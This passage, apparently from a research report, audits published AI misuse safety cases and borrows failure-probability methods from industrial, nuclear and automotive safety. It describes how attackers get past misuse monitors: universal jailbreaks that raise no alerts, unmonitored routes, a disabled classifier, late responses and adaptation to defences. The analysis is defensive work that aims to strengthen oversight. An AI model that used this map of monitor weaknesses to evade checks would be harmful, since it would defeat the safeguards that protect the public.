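The coverage figure is the most complete answer in the audit, but a monitor that reads everything may still block some content too late. OpenAI disclosed that users might briefly see prohibited biological information in a summary of the model's reasoning, or in the agent's visible steps, even when the system later blocks the final answer. It believed these fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm, but reported no test of this. It also planned to give vetted customers a less restricted version, and called the added risk minimal because of the vetting, but gave no figure for that risk.

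The most useful evidence on dependence between the layers of defence came from an outside tester, FAR.AI, which spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three weaknesses that got past some layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI also judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, so its warning concerns how the layers depend on one another more than their overall strength.

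#### Enforcement

The enforcement claim depends on the probability that OpenAI stops a project before it causes severe harm, given that the project has got past blocking. The rest of the document contains four pieces of evidence that might provide this probability, but none of them does.

The closest evidence OpenAI reported for the enforcement claim is a two-day exercise in which staff banned every active red-teamer. It shows that the process from flag to ban can work. But red-teamers who try many attacks will usually fail often and trigger many alerts, while the enforcement claim is about someone whose harmful requests got through, perhaps with a universal jailbreak that triggered no alerts. OpenAI did not report how many of the banned people had obtained harmful help, or whether it would have caught them from their successful conversations alone.

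The reliability figure of over 99.9% covers only the two real-time monitors, not the later scans, the queue for human review or the staff who decide on bans.

In OpenAI's threat model, an attacker needs weeks or months of help, which suggests how much time is available for review. Experts who tried the agent without its usual refusals also said that its mistakes could set back people with some experience by months. That would leave time for a slow review, but OpenAI did not report how long its review takes. The threat model also includes experts who want help with known biological threats. An expert may need help with fewer steps than a novice does, so a review that is fast enough to stop a novice could be too slow to stop an expert.

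OpenAI described measures to stop banned users from returning through other accounts. Its threat model lists banned users returning, people using several accounts and people taking over others' accounts as possible weaknesses. The published tests focus on jailbreaks and include no results for these three.

The verdict on the enforcement claim is therefore "unknown", because the public document contains no figure that supports it. The claim may still be true, and OpenAI may have better evidence internally.

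A reader can still calculate how well enforcement would have to work. Let b be the probability that blocking fails to stop a project, and e the probability that enforcement then fails too. The probability that both fail is

q = b × e

Without evidence about e, a cautious reader has to set it to 1, which gives enforcement no credit. If the developer instead needs q to be at most 1.5%, as in the earlier break-even example, enforcement must stop at least 1 − 0.015/b of the projects that get past blocking:

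| Chance that blocking fails, b | Share that enforcement must then stop in time |
|---|---|
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 20% | 92.5% |

A developer could test this at reasonable cost. To support the 85% figure with 95% confidence, enforcement would have to stop, in time, all of 19 independent projects that got past blocking. OpenAI already had some material for such a test in its red-teamers' most dangerous submissions and the UK AI Security Institute's universal attacks. It could have asked testers to use those methods from ordinary accounts, without telling the enforcement team, and recorded how many the team caught and how long this took. The test would have to run before the patches were applied, or on an unpatched copy of the system.

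#### Access control

The access control claim is about theft of the model, not about which customers may use it. A thief who copied the helpful-only version could run it on other computers, where OpenAI's classifiers and account bans would not apply. Theft would therefore be a common-cause failure, defeating every misuse safeguard at once. A 1% chance that attackers had a stolen copy would raise each project's failure probability by up to one percentage point.

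OpenAI lists its defences, including limits on outgoing data, security monitoring and a programme to detect untrustworthy insiders, but reports no tests of them and no probability of theft. This gap is easier to excuse than the one for enforcement, because publishing details could help a thief and there are few past thefts from which to estimate a rate. But the security monitors can also miss an attack or raise an alert too late, so the same seven questions apply to them.

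#### Validity

None of the three claims has an expiry date. OpenAI promised regular safety reviews after release and named developments that could change its threat model, such as capable models from other companies, political tensions and easier access to laboratory services, but it did not specify how large a change would require a new test. The red-teamers worked partly with early versions of the monitors, so some results were already out of date at launch and probably understated the protection.

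### Omissions and choices of scope

An assessment can reasonably leave out a monitor's failure probability as outside its scope if its conclusion doesn't depend on the monitor. A reviewer can test this by deleting every mention of the monitor and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the assessment needed the failure probability.

Murray and colleagues built nine cyber models using a method from the research organisation SaferAI, and deliberately left developers' monitors out of scope. The omission becomes an error only if someone later uses the results to estimate the risk from a safeguarded product.

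*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* builds on that method and adds a factor for how a developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers. It is lower for restricted access and can be higher when anyone can download the model, partly because users can then remove its safety layers. This implies that the public value already includes some working safeguards, but the model has no term for their failure. A user could add one by splitting the factor:

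s = (1 − q) × s_working + q × s_failed

In an invented example, restricted access cuts harm to a tenth of the public level when the restrictions work, and harm returns to the full public level when they fail. With a q of 5%, s is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, or 45% more than the 0.1 that a user would enter without accounting for failure. The paper describes its evidence as weakest on the effect of release conditions and proposes replacing its illustrative values with audited measurements of safeguards.

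Google DeepMind's proposed misuse safety case (Shah et al., April 2025) differs because its conclusion can depend on monitors. A red team tests the safeguards, so any misses it finds count toward that conclusion. But Shah and colleagues concede that the result measures difficulty rather than risk.

| Assessment | Does it have a term for the developer's monitor? | Verdict | What a user should add |
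|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's risk-modelling method | No, though a modeller could add the monitor as a step | Choice of scope | The chance that an attacker gets past the monitor |
| SaferAI's nine cyber models | No, because the attackers already have AI | Choice of scope | The same, before applying the result to a safeguarded product |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | Only within a general factor for release conditions | Partial omission | Separate values for working and failed safeguards |
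| Google DeepMind's misuse safety case | Only through red-team results, with no probability | Omission, partly acknowledged | Outages, exemptions and late responses, plus a link from red-team results to risk |

The worked case by Clymer and colleagues belongs between the last two because it converts red-team results into a risk estimate but treats coverage and availability as either true or false.

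### What an outside audit can miss

An outside reviewer can show that a number is unpublished, but not that the developer lacks it. OpenAI's internal report may contain some of the numbers missing here. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold a list of exempt customers or the exact wording of a successful jailbreak, but a weaker reason to withhold the median time from an alert to a ban.

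Carlucci and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure. The public would get combined or redacted figures, and an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would get the full data in confidence. Their examples include the share of activity under monitoring, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exemptions. A misuse audit could use the same figures to answer the questions about coverage and response time.

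A developer could also answer all seven questions badly. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases "paper safety" when they have become a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision. A company under pressure to fill in a form might report recall on easy test items, or the response time for its most obvious alerts. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether each answer fits the attacker in the threat model, and Rohlinger and colleagues' results suggest that even experts may disagree about this.

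The questions also depend on a complete list of routes into the model. If a reviewer had asked Anthropic about coverage in February 2026, its answer would probably have left out the human-feedback platforms. A list of routes compiled from access keys, billing records and server logs would have given the reviewer a better chance of finding the gap.

The seven questions don't cover every error. All seven could have good answers for a monitor that still enforces a policy permitting a dangerous technique, or that protects against the wrong kind of attacker. To find these errors, the reviewer still needs an open-ended search for defeaters.

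## How other engineering fields count the failure of a protective system

Fuel depot engineers have to state how likely their protective systems are to fail, even though those systems may do nothing visible for years. They have standard methods for this, and nuclear engineers, vehicle designers and security planners have others. Several of these methods would suit misuse monitors with little change, but some assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail.

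### Probability of failure on demand

Suppose that a petrol tank has a valve that should close automatically when the tank is nearly full. The valve's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it stays open when the petrol reaches that level. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses this probability to define four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the bands for systems that rarely have to act:

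| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

In the earlier break-even example, monitoring could fail in at most 1.5% of attackers' projects. That target is within SIL 1, the least demanding level. The illustrative failure probability of 15% from the four-factor formula is too high for any level. But a developer can't claim a level from a miss rate alone, because the standard also covers how engineers design, test and modify the system, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

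These bands are for systems that have to act at most once a year. For busier systems, engineers count dangerous failures per hour, partly because a fault in a busy system soon causes an accident that reveals it, so accidents happen about as often as faults do. Misuse monitors are busy too, but successful misuse may not reveal the fault, so one attacker after another can exploit it. The expected number of successful projects is therefore still the number of projects multiplied by the probability of failure on demand, provided that attackers don't time their projects to coincide with faults.

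### Hidden faults and test intervals

*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) calculates this probability as the average share of time in which a protective system cannot act. It depends on how long faults go undetected. Diagnostic software reports some faults at once, a periodic proof test finds others, and the rest stay hidden until a real emergency. Similarly, a misuse monitor that crashes may trigger an alert, and a test request can reveal a wrong setting, but the monitor's inability to detect a new jailbreak may stay hidden until an attacker uses that jailbreak.

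For faults that only a proof test finds, there is a simple formula. Suppose that faults appear at a constant rate λ and that engineers test the system at intervals of T. The chance that the system has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The average over the whole interval is

(1/T) ∫ λt dt = λT/2

with the integral running from 0 to T. In other words, a fault starts on average halfway between two tests, so it lasts for half an interval. If a system develops one hidden fault every ten years, the probability of failure on demand is

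- 5% with yearly tests;
- 0.4% with monthly tests;
- 0.014% with daily tests.

More frequent testing is enough to move the same equipment from the SIL 1 band to the SIL 3 band. Repair time adds to the probability that the equipment is unavailable when needed.

The switched-off classifiers on Anthropic's feedback platforms were a hidden fault of this kind, and a daily test request would have revealed it within a day. Periodic testing arguably suits misuse monitors better than chemical plants. Fully testing a safety valve can mean stopping production, but a harmful test request costs almost nothing, so a developer could send one through every route every day.

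The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. If a quick test at intervals of T₁ finds only a share E of them, and a full inspection at intervals of T₂ finds the rest, the average becomes

λ[E × T₁ + (1 − E) × T₂] / 2

If a protective system develops one fault every ten years, a daily test finds 90% of faults and a yearly inspection finds the others, the-probability that the system fails when needed is 0.5%. A perfect monthly test would do slightly better. A developer that already sends daily test requests should therefore focus on the faults those tests can't reveal, such as a classifier that blocks blatant requests but has stopped recognising subtle ones.

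Engineers can estimate E from their records. In *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) describe oxygen sensors that get a quick check every three months and a full test every year. From the 16 failed sensors found by quick checks and the 35 found by full tests, they estimate that a quick check detects 42% of faults. The sensors work in groups of six, and each group needs only two working sensors. The quick checks cut a group's probability of failure from 1.03% to 0.21%, and moving the same number of checks towards the end of the year cut it by about another 10%.

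Imperfect tests can affect a protective system's failure probability more than the layout of its equipment. The 61508 Association gives an example with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two shut-off valves. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777. A larger allowance for common-cause failures among the sensors and input modules lowers this to 717, and accounting for realistic test quality then lowers it to 295. In all three calculations, the valves account for about 80% of the failure probability and the electronics for less than 0.2%. Misuse monitoring may have a similar imbalance if a developer keeps improving its classifier while the staff who act on alerts remain slow.

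### Layers that earn credit

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and the independent switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. Afterwards, a joint group of industry and regulators suggested that depots use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable their protection had to be.

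The analyst estimates how often something happens that could start an accident, then multiplies by the probability that each layer of protection fails:

accident frequency = starting frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

where PFD is a layer's probability of failure on demand. There may be further factors, such as the chance that the vapour ignites. The analyst compares the result with a target, and if it is too high, the company has to improve a layer or add one.

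Each layer counted divides the estimate by ten or more, so analysts may be tempted to count too many. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance, therefore sets three conditions for counting a layer. The layer must be effective, meaning it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time without help from another layer. It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident. It must also be auditable, so that the company can keep checking that it works. If a layer includes people, these checks include practical exercises.

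An alarm for a high petrol level does not count as a layer under these rules, because somebody or something still has to stop the flow. A company also generally cannot count an operator's response to an alarm if the accident started with the same operator forgetting to stop the pump. A layer may sometimes share parts with the normal control system, but the company has to show that the two are independent enough, and the layer can then reduce the estimated risk by at most a factor of ten.

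The rules also limit how reliable a company may assume its systems are. If a control system does not meet the relevant safety standard, the analyst must assume at least one dangerous failure about every eleven years, even if the records suggest a lower rate. HSE treats an operator who has to respond to an alarm as part of the safety system and typically assumes that the operator fails one time in ten. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may be able to claim one in a hundred.

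Applied to misuse safeguards, the conditions would give results like these:

| Safeguard | Separate layer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks answers | Yes | It detects misuse and acts on it |
| Alerts in a queue that nobody has to read | No | Nobody acts on them |
| Staff who review only what the classifier flags | No | A miss by the classifier defeats both |
| Separate review of account histories, with power to suspend | Yes, if it is fast enough | It can stop a project that the classifier missed |
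| Staff training | No | It helps other layers but stops no attacker by itself |

The reviewers in the third row, like the second stage of a two-stage classifier, see only what the first stage flags, so they can't catch what it misses. If a developer expects two serious misuse projects a year, and its classifier and reviewers each fail one time in ten, multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.02 successful projects a year. The correct figure is at least 0.2, because the reviewers never see the projects that the classifier misses.

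Even in a mature field, companies often claim more risk reduction than they can justify. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses from fuel depots. Many failed to show that their protective layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to use the same level sensor or controller. Most took a failure probability of 0.1 for gauges and operators from the standard, without evidence from the site. One analysis cut its estimated risk by a factor of ten on the basis of staff training, fire alarms and emergency procedures. None explained how it had identified the events that could start an overflow, and only one included a sensitivity analysis.

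Reviewers could at least see and challenge these mistakes, because each analysis listed its layers and gave them numbers. Eleven of the 15 analyses also recommended new or better overfill protection, so a flawed analysis often still led to a sensible decision. The rules for earning credit can apply to AI with little change, since they concern what counts as evidence and don't depend on how the equipment works.

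### A branch for every failure

Nuclear engineers need more detail than LOPA gives, because an accident can develop in many ways. They draw an event tree, which starts with an event such as a loss of outside power and branches at each protective system or human response, depending on whether it works or fails. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome with its own probability.

The four-factor formula for misuse monitoring is a small event tree. With the same illustrative values as before, it gives

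| Outcome of an attacker's project | Probability (rounded) |
|---|---|
| It never passes through the monitor | 1.0% |
| It does, but the monitor is off | 0.1% |
| The monitor is running but does not flag it | 9.9% |
| The monitor flags it, but the response is too late | 4.5% |
| Monitoring stops it | 84.6% |

The first four outcomes still add up to 15%, but they aren't equally harmful. An attacker whom staff stop too late has left a record that investigators can use, while one who used an unmonitored route may have left none. An event tree lets a developer assign a different level of harm to each outcome instead of treating every failure as total.

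When one person checks another's work, THERP, a method that nuclear analysts use to estimate human error, raises the second person's failure probability according to how closely the two are connected. If a reviewer working alone would miss 10% of cases, THERP's formula for high dependence gives a 55% chance that the reviewer will miss a case a colleague has already missed. A developer that requires two reviewers to agree before it dismisses an alert should expect far less than a tenfold improvement if the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict.

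Engineers often use a fault tree to find the probability for a branch. The tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. "Or" gates join causes that can each produce the failure alone, and "and" gates join causes that produce it only together. The analyst looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the failure. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure. A fault tree for Anthropic's feedback platforms would have had a single point of failure, because one software flag turned off both blocking and logging.

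Brissaud and Oliveira compared fault trees with three other methods on six versions of the same system and got very similar results, so the choice of method probably matters less than the inputs. But they warn that an analyst who combines average probabilities in a fault tree will get the wrong average for the whole system. Suppose that two monitors each develop a hidden fault every ten years and that staff test both on the same day each year. Each is unavailable 5% of the time, and multiplying gives 0.25% for both being unavailable at once. The correct figure is λ²T²/3, or 0.33%, where λ is the fault rate and T is the time between tests, because both monitors are most likely to be faulty just before the test. Testing them six months apart would lower it to about 0.21% with the same number of tests.

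### Monitors in self-driving cars

A self-driving car often has a controller that drives and a separate safety monitor that brakes if a crash seems imminent. Engineers estimate the accident rate as

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − monitor coverage)

The hazard rate is how often the controller gets the car into a situation that would end in a crash without the monitor. Monitor coverage here is the share of those crashes that the monitor prevents. It combines what this report calls detection and response, and is unrelated to the share of use that passes through a monitor.

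The formula is attractive because engineers can measure its two parts separately, which takes far less driving than counting accidents. It seems they could also measure the monitor once and reuse the result as the controller improves. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested that idea in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They took five versions of a neural-network controller from successive stages of its training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios, with and without the same safety monitor.

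The table compares the second version with the fifth in the easiest traffic:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

The controller became 42% safer, but the car as a whole became slightly more dangerous. The controller had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. Across all four levels of traffic, an engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the accident rate by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their simulated car was unrealistically unsafe and that the numbers don't apply to real cars. Their result shows that this can happen, and they advise retesting the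 whole system after every change to the controller.

The same could happen when a developer improves a model's refusals. Suppose an old model fails to refuse 100 harmful requests. The monitor catches 95% of the 90 easy ones and 20% of the 10 hard ones, so it misses 12.5 on average. A new model then refuses 80 of the easy requests. The monitor now misses 8.5 of the remaining 20, so its miss rate has risen from 12.5% to 42.5% although nobody has changed it. The system is safer, but a developer who reused the old miss rate would expect only 2.5 misses.

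Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, are more optimistic about separating the safety system from the AI. They argue that an independent safety system, built with conventional technology, lets engineers treat the AI as a black box and even keep training it during use. They model this on a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown. If the AI replaces a controller that kept the system safe, the monitor must detect trouble before the system becomes unsafe, and the old controller must then be able to keep it safe.

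This is convincing for a reactor, because engineers can define its unsafe states by temperature and pressure, whatever the controller does. No instrument measures whether a paragraph would help somebody build a weapon. Anthropic passes flagged biology requests to a weaker model, which probably provides the safe fallback, but its classifier still has to recognise those requests. Until a monitor can recognise them reliably for any model, the warning from Terrosi and colleagues applies.

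*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) also shows how to include a monitor's failures in a larger model. Its model includes the probability that a self-driving car overlooks a hazard. The car can also notice a hazard late, when braking may no longer prevent a crash. The researchers estimated how often hazards occur and how long they last from recordings of German motorways, which contained over 16,000 hazards. For inputs without data, they varied the value to see how much the accident rate changed.

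They also found that the car's perception can fail more often than the target accident rate, because most failures happen when there is no hazard to miss. Similarly, a misuse monitor can go down briefly without missing an attack if no attacker is active at the time. But nobody has records of 16,000 attempts at catastrophic misuse from which to estimate how often outages would be harmless.

### Protection that has to arrive in time

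Unlike a fuel depot's engineers, the people who guard nuclear material expect an opponent. They commonly rate a site's physical protection with a formula that Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, helped to develop:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means guards reach the intruders before they finish, and neutralisation means the guards then stop them. Detection contributes only if it leaves the guards enough time to arrive. An alarm counts as detection only after somebody has confirmed that it is real.

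As an invented example, suppose that guards need five minutes to respond and that thieves pass three sensors:

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the thieves still need | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 12 minutes | Yes |
| Building door | 80% | 7 minutes | Yes |
| Vault | 95% | 3 minutes | No |

If the sensors fail independently, the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90%. The best sensor adds nothing because it detects the thieves too late. If the guards defeat the thieves in 80% of interruptions, effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If the guards needed eight minutes to arrive, only detection at the fence would be early enough, and effectiveness would drop to 40% with the same sensors and guards.

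A developer could use this method for account reviews. Suppose that a weapons project takes 28 days, that a review at the end of each week has a 40% chance of flagging it, and that staff take ten days to act on a flag. Only the first two reviews leave enough time to act, so the chance of stopping the project is 64%, compared with an 87% chance that at least one of the four reviews flags it. Cutting the response time to three days would raise the chance of stopping it to 78% without any improvement in detection. These figures assume that the reviews miss independently, which would be wrong for an attacker whose method never triggers a flag. The equivalent of neutralisation is the chance that a ban stops the attacker, which it does only if they can't open another account.

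Physical protection analysts rate a site by its weakest path because they assume a competent thief will find it. Doing the same would help a misuse safety case. A developer who reports the share of traffic that its classifiers read is describing the average path, but if one route has no monitor, effectiveness on the weakest path is zero.

The other habit is to specify the attackers in advance. Regulators define a design basis threat, which sets out the number, skills and equipment of the attackers a site must defeat. Nobody then has to estimate how likely an attack is. The US nuclear regulator also has mock attackers test the guards at each power plant at least once every three years. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues specifies its attackers as novices with less than $30,000. Most published assessments lack an equivalent of the mock attack, such as a red-team test of whole projects.

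### Opponents who respond to the defence

Event trees are less reliable when some branches are an opponent's decisions. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with a large event tree. Experts assigned probabilities to the terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use, in the same way as they did to technical steps. A committee of the US National Research Council criticised this in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and recommended that the department not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the method.

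The committee's central objection was that terrorists observe defences and adapt to them, so their choices don't have fixed probabilities. In an invented example, attackers can use either a monitored product, where 20% of projects succeed, or a partner's platform, where 15% do. Experts expect 80% of attackers to choose the product, which gives an overall success rate of 19%. The developer then improves the product's monitor until only 5% of projects there succeed. If 80% of attackers still choose the product, the overall rate falls to 7%. If the attackers notice the change and all move to the partner's platform, it falls only to 15%.

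The committee recommended models that treat the attacker as a decision-maker. In a decision tree, the attacker takes whichever branch best serves their aims, given the visible defences. In an attacker–defender model, the defender looks for the investment that leaves the attacker's best remaining option as weak as possible. Game theory extends this to cases where each side has to guess what the other will do. All of these models calculate the probability that an attacker picks a certain route instead of relying on experts to supply it.

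These models also need assumptions about what attackers want and know. A perfectly informed attacker would always find the unmonitored route, but it is too pessimistic to assume the same of a novice who copies a jailbreak from the internet. A developer could report results for both, which in this example would be 7% and 15%. The range is wide, but it shows that closing the gap on the partner's platform would now help more than further work on the product.

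### Can anyone supply the numbers?

The methods from process safety depend on failure rates that stay roughly constant. Engineers can look up how often a type of valve sticks, because thousands of similar valves have been in use for years. Even so, their models can be badly wrong. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. Engineers revised the analysis and improved the protection against helium, a hazard that does not adapt to new safeguards.

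Failure rates for misuse monitors change whenever the model, the monitor or the attackers change. The hidden-fault formula can still give a rough estimate. If a new universal jailbreak appears about once a year, and the developer takes a month to find it and a week to fix it, attackers have a way past the monitor about 10% of the time. But the formula assumes that demands on the system are unrelated to its faults. This is true of a stuck valve, which doesn't make anyone more likely to overfill a tank, but a published jailbreak attracts people who want to use it. If half of the year's misuse projects take place in those five weeks, the monitor fails in half of all projects.

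Feakins and colleagues nevertheless want AI developers to adopt more from safety-critical engineering, including integrity levels. They suggest that levels developers already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, may be equivalent. Ee and colleagues make a related case for layered defences. They argue that advanced AI resembles the fields that rely on such defences: failures have serious consequences, the systems are complex, and it is hard to predict what will go wrong.

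The resemblance between integrity levels and AI Safety Levels is fairly superficial at present. An integrity level sets a limit on how often a protective function may fail, while an AI Safety Level specifies which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Anthropic's published standard for misuse is largely qualitative, but a developer could attach a maximum failure probability to each AI Safety Level.

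There are serious doubts about whether it could show that it had met such a limit. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and they acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels. They also cite work by Alexander and colleagues on how hard it is in practice to apply safety-case methods to security, where the threat is an opponent. Greenblatt, another critic they discuss, believes that safety cases make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case includes collecting evidence throughout development.

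Winther and Fredriksen raise a more technical doubt. Researchers showed in the early 1990s that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical software needs. This is a strong objection to a claim that a monitor fails once in a million projects, but a much weaker one to a claimed failure rate of 1%, which about 300 independent test projects without a failure would support. The tests would be expensive, but a company that sells a dangerous model to the public can reasonably be expected to pay for them.

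The result would still go out of date. Jaradat and Punnekkat address this problem in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* by treating every failure rate in a safety case as an assumption to check during use. They calculate how high each important component's failure rate could go before the whole system misses its target, and record that limit in a "safety contract" linked to the relevant part of the argument. If the observed rate exceeds the limit, engineers have to reopen that part.

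Their own example, an automated factory vehicle, shows a weakness of the method. The control system's limit is about one dangerous failure in 30 million years, so no factory could tell by counting failures whether the actual rate was twice the limit. A misuse monitor's limits would be much easier to check. A contract might require the developer to reopen the safety case if a daily test request gets through on any route, if staff take more than three days to act on a flag, or if more than 1.5% of a new round of test projects succeed.
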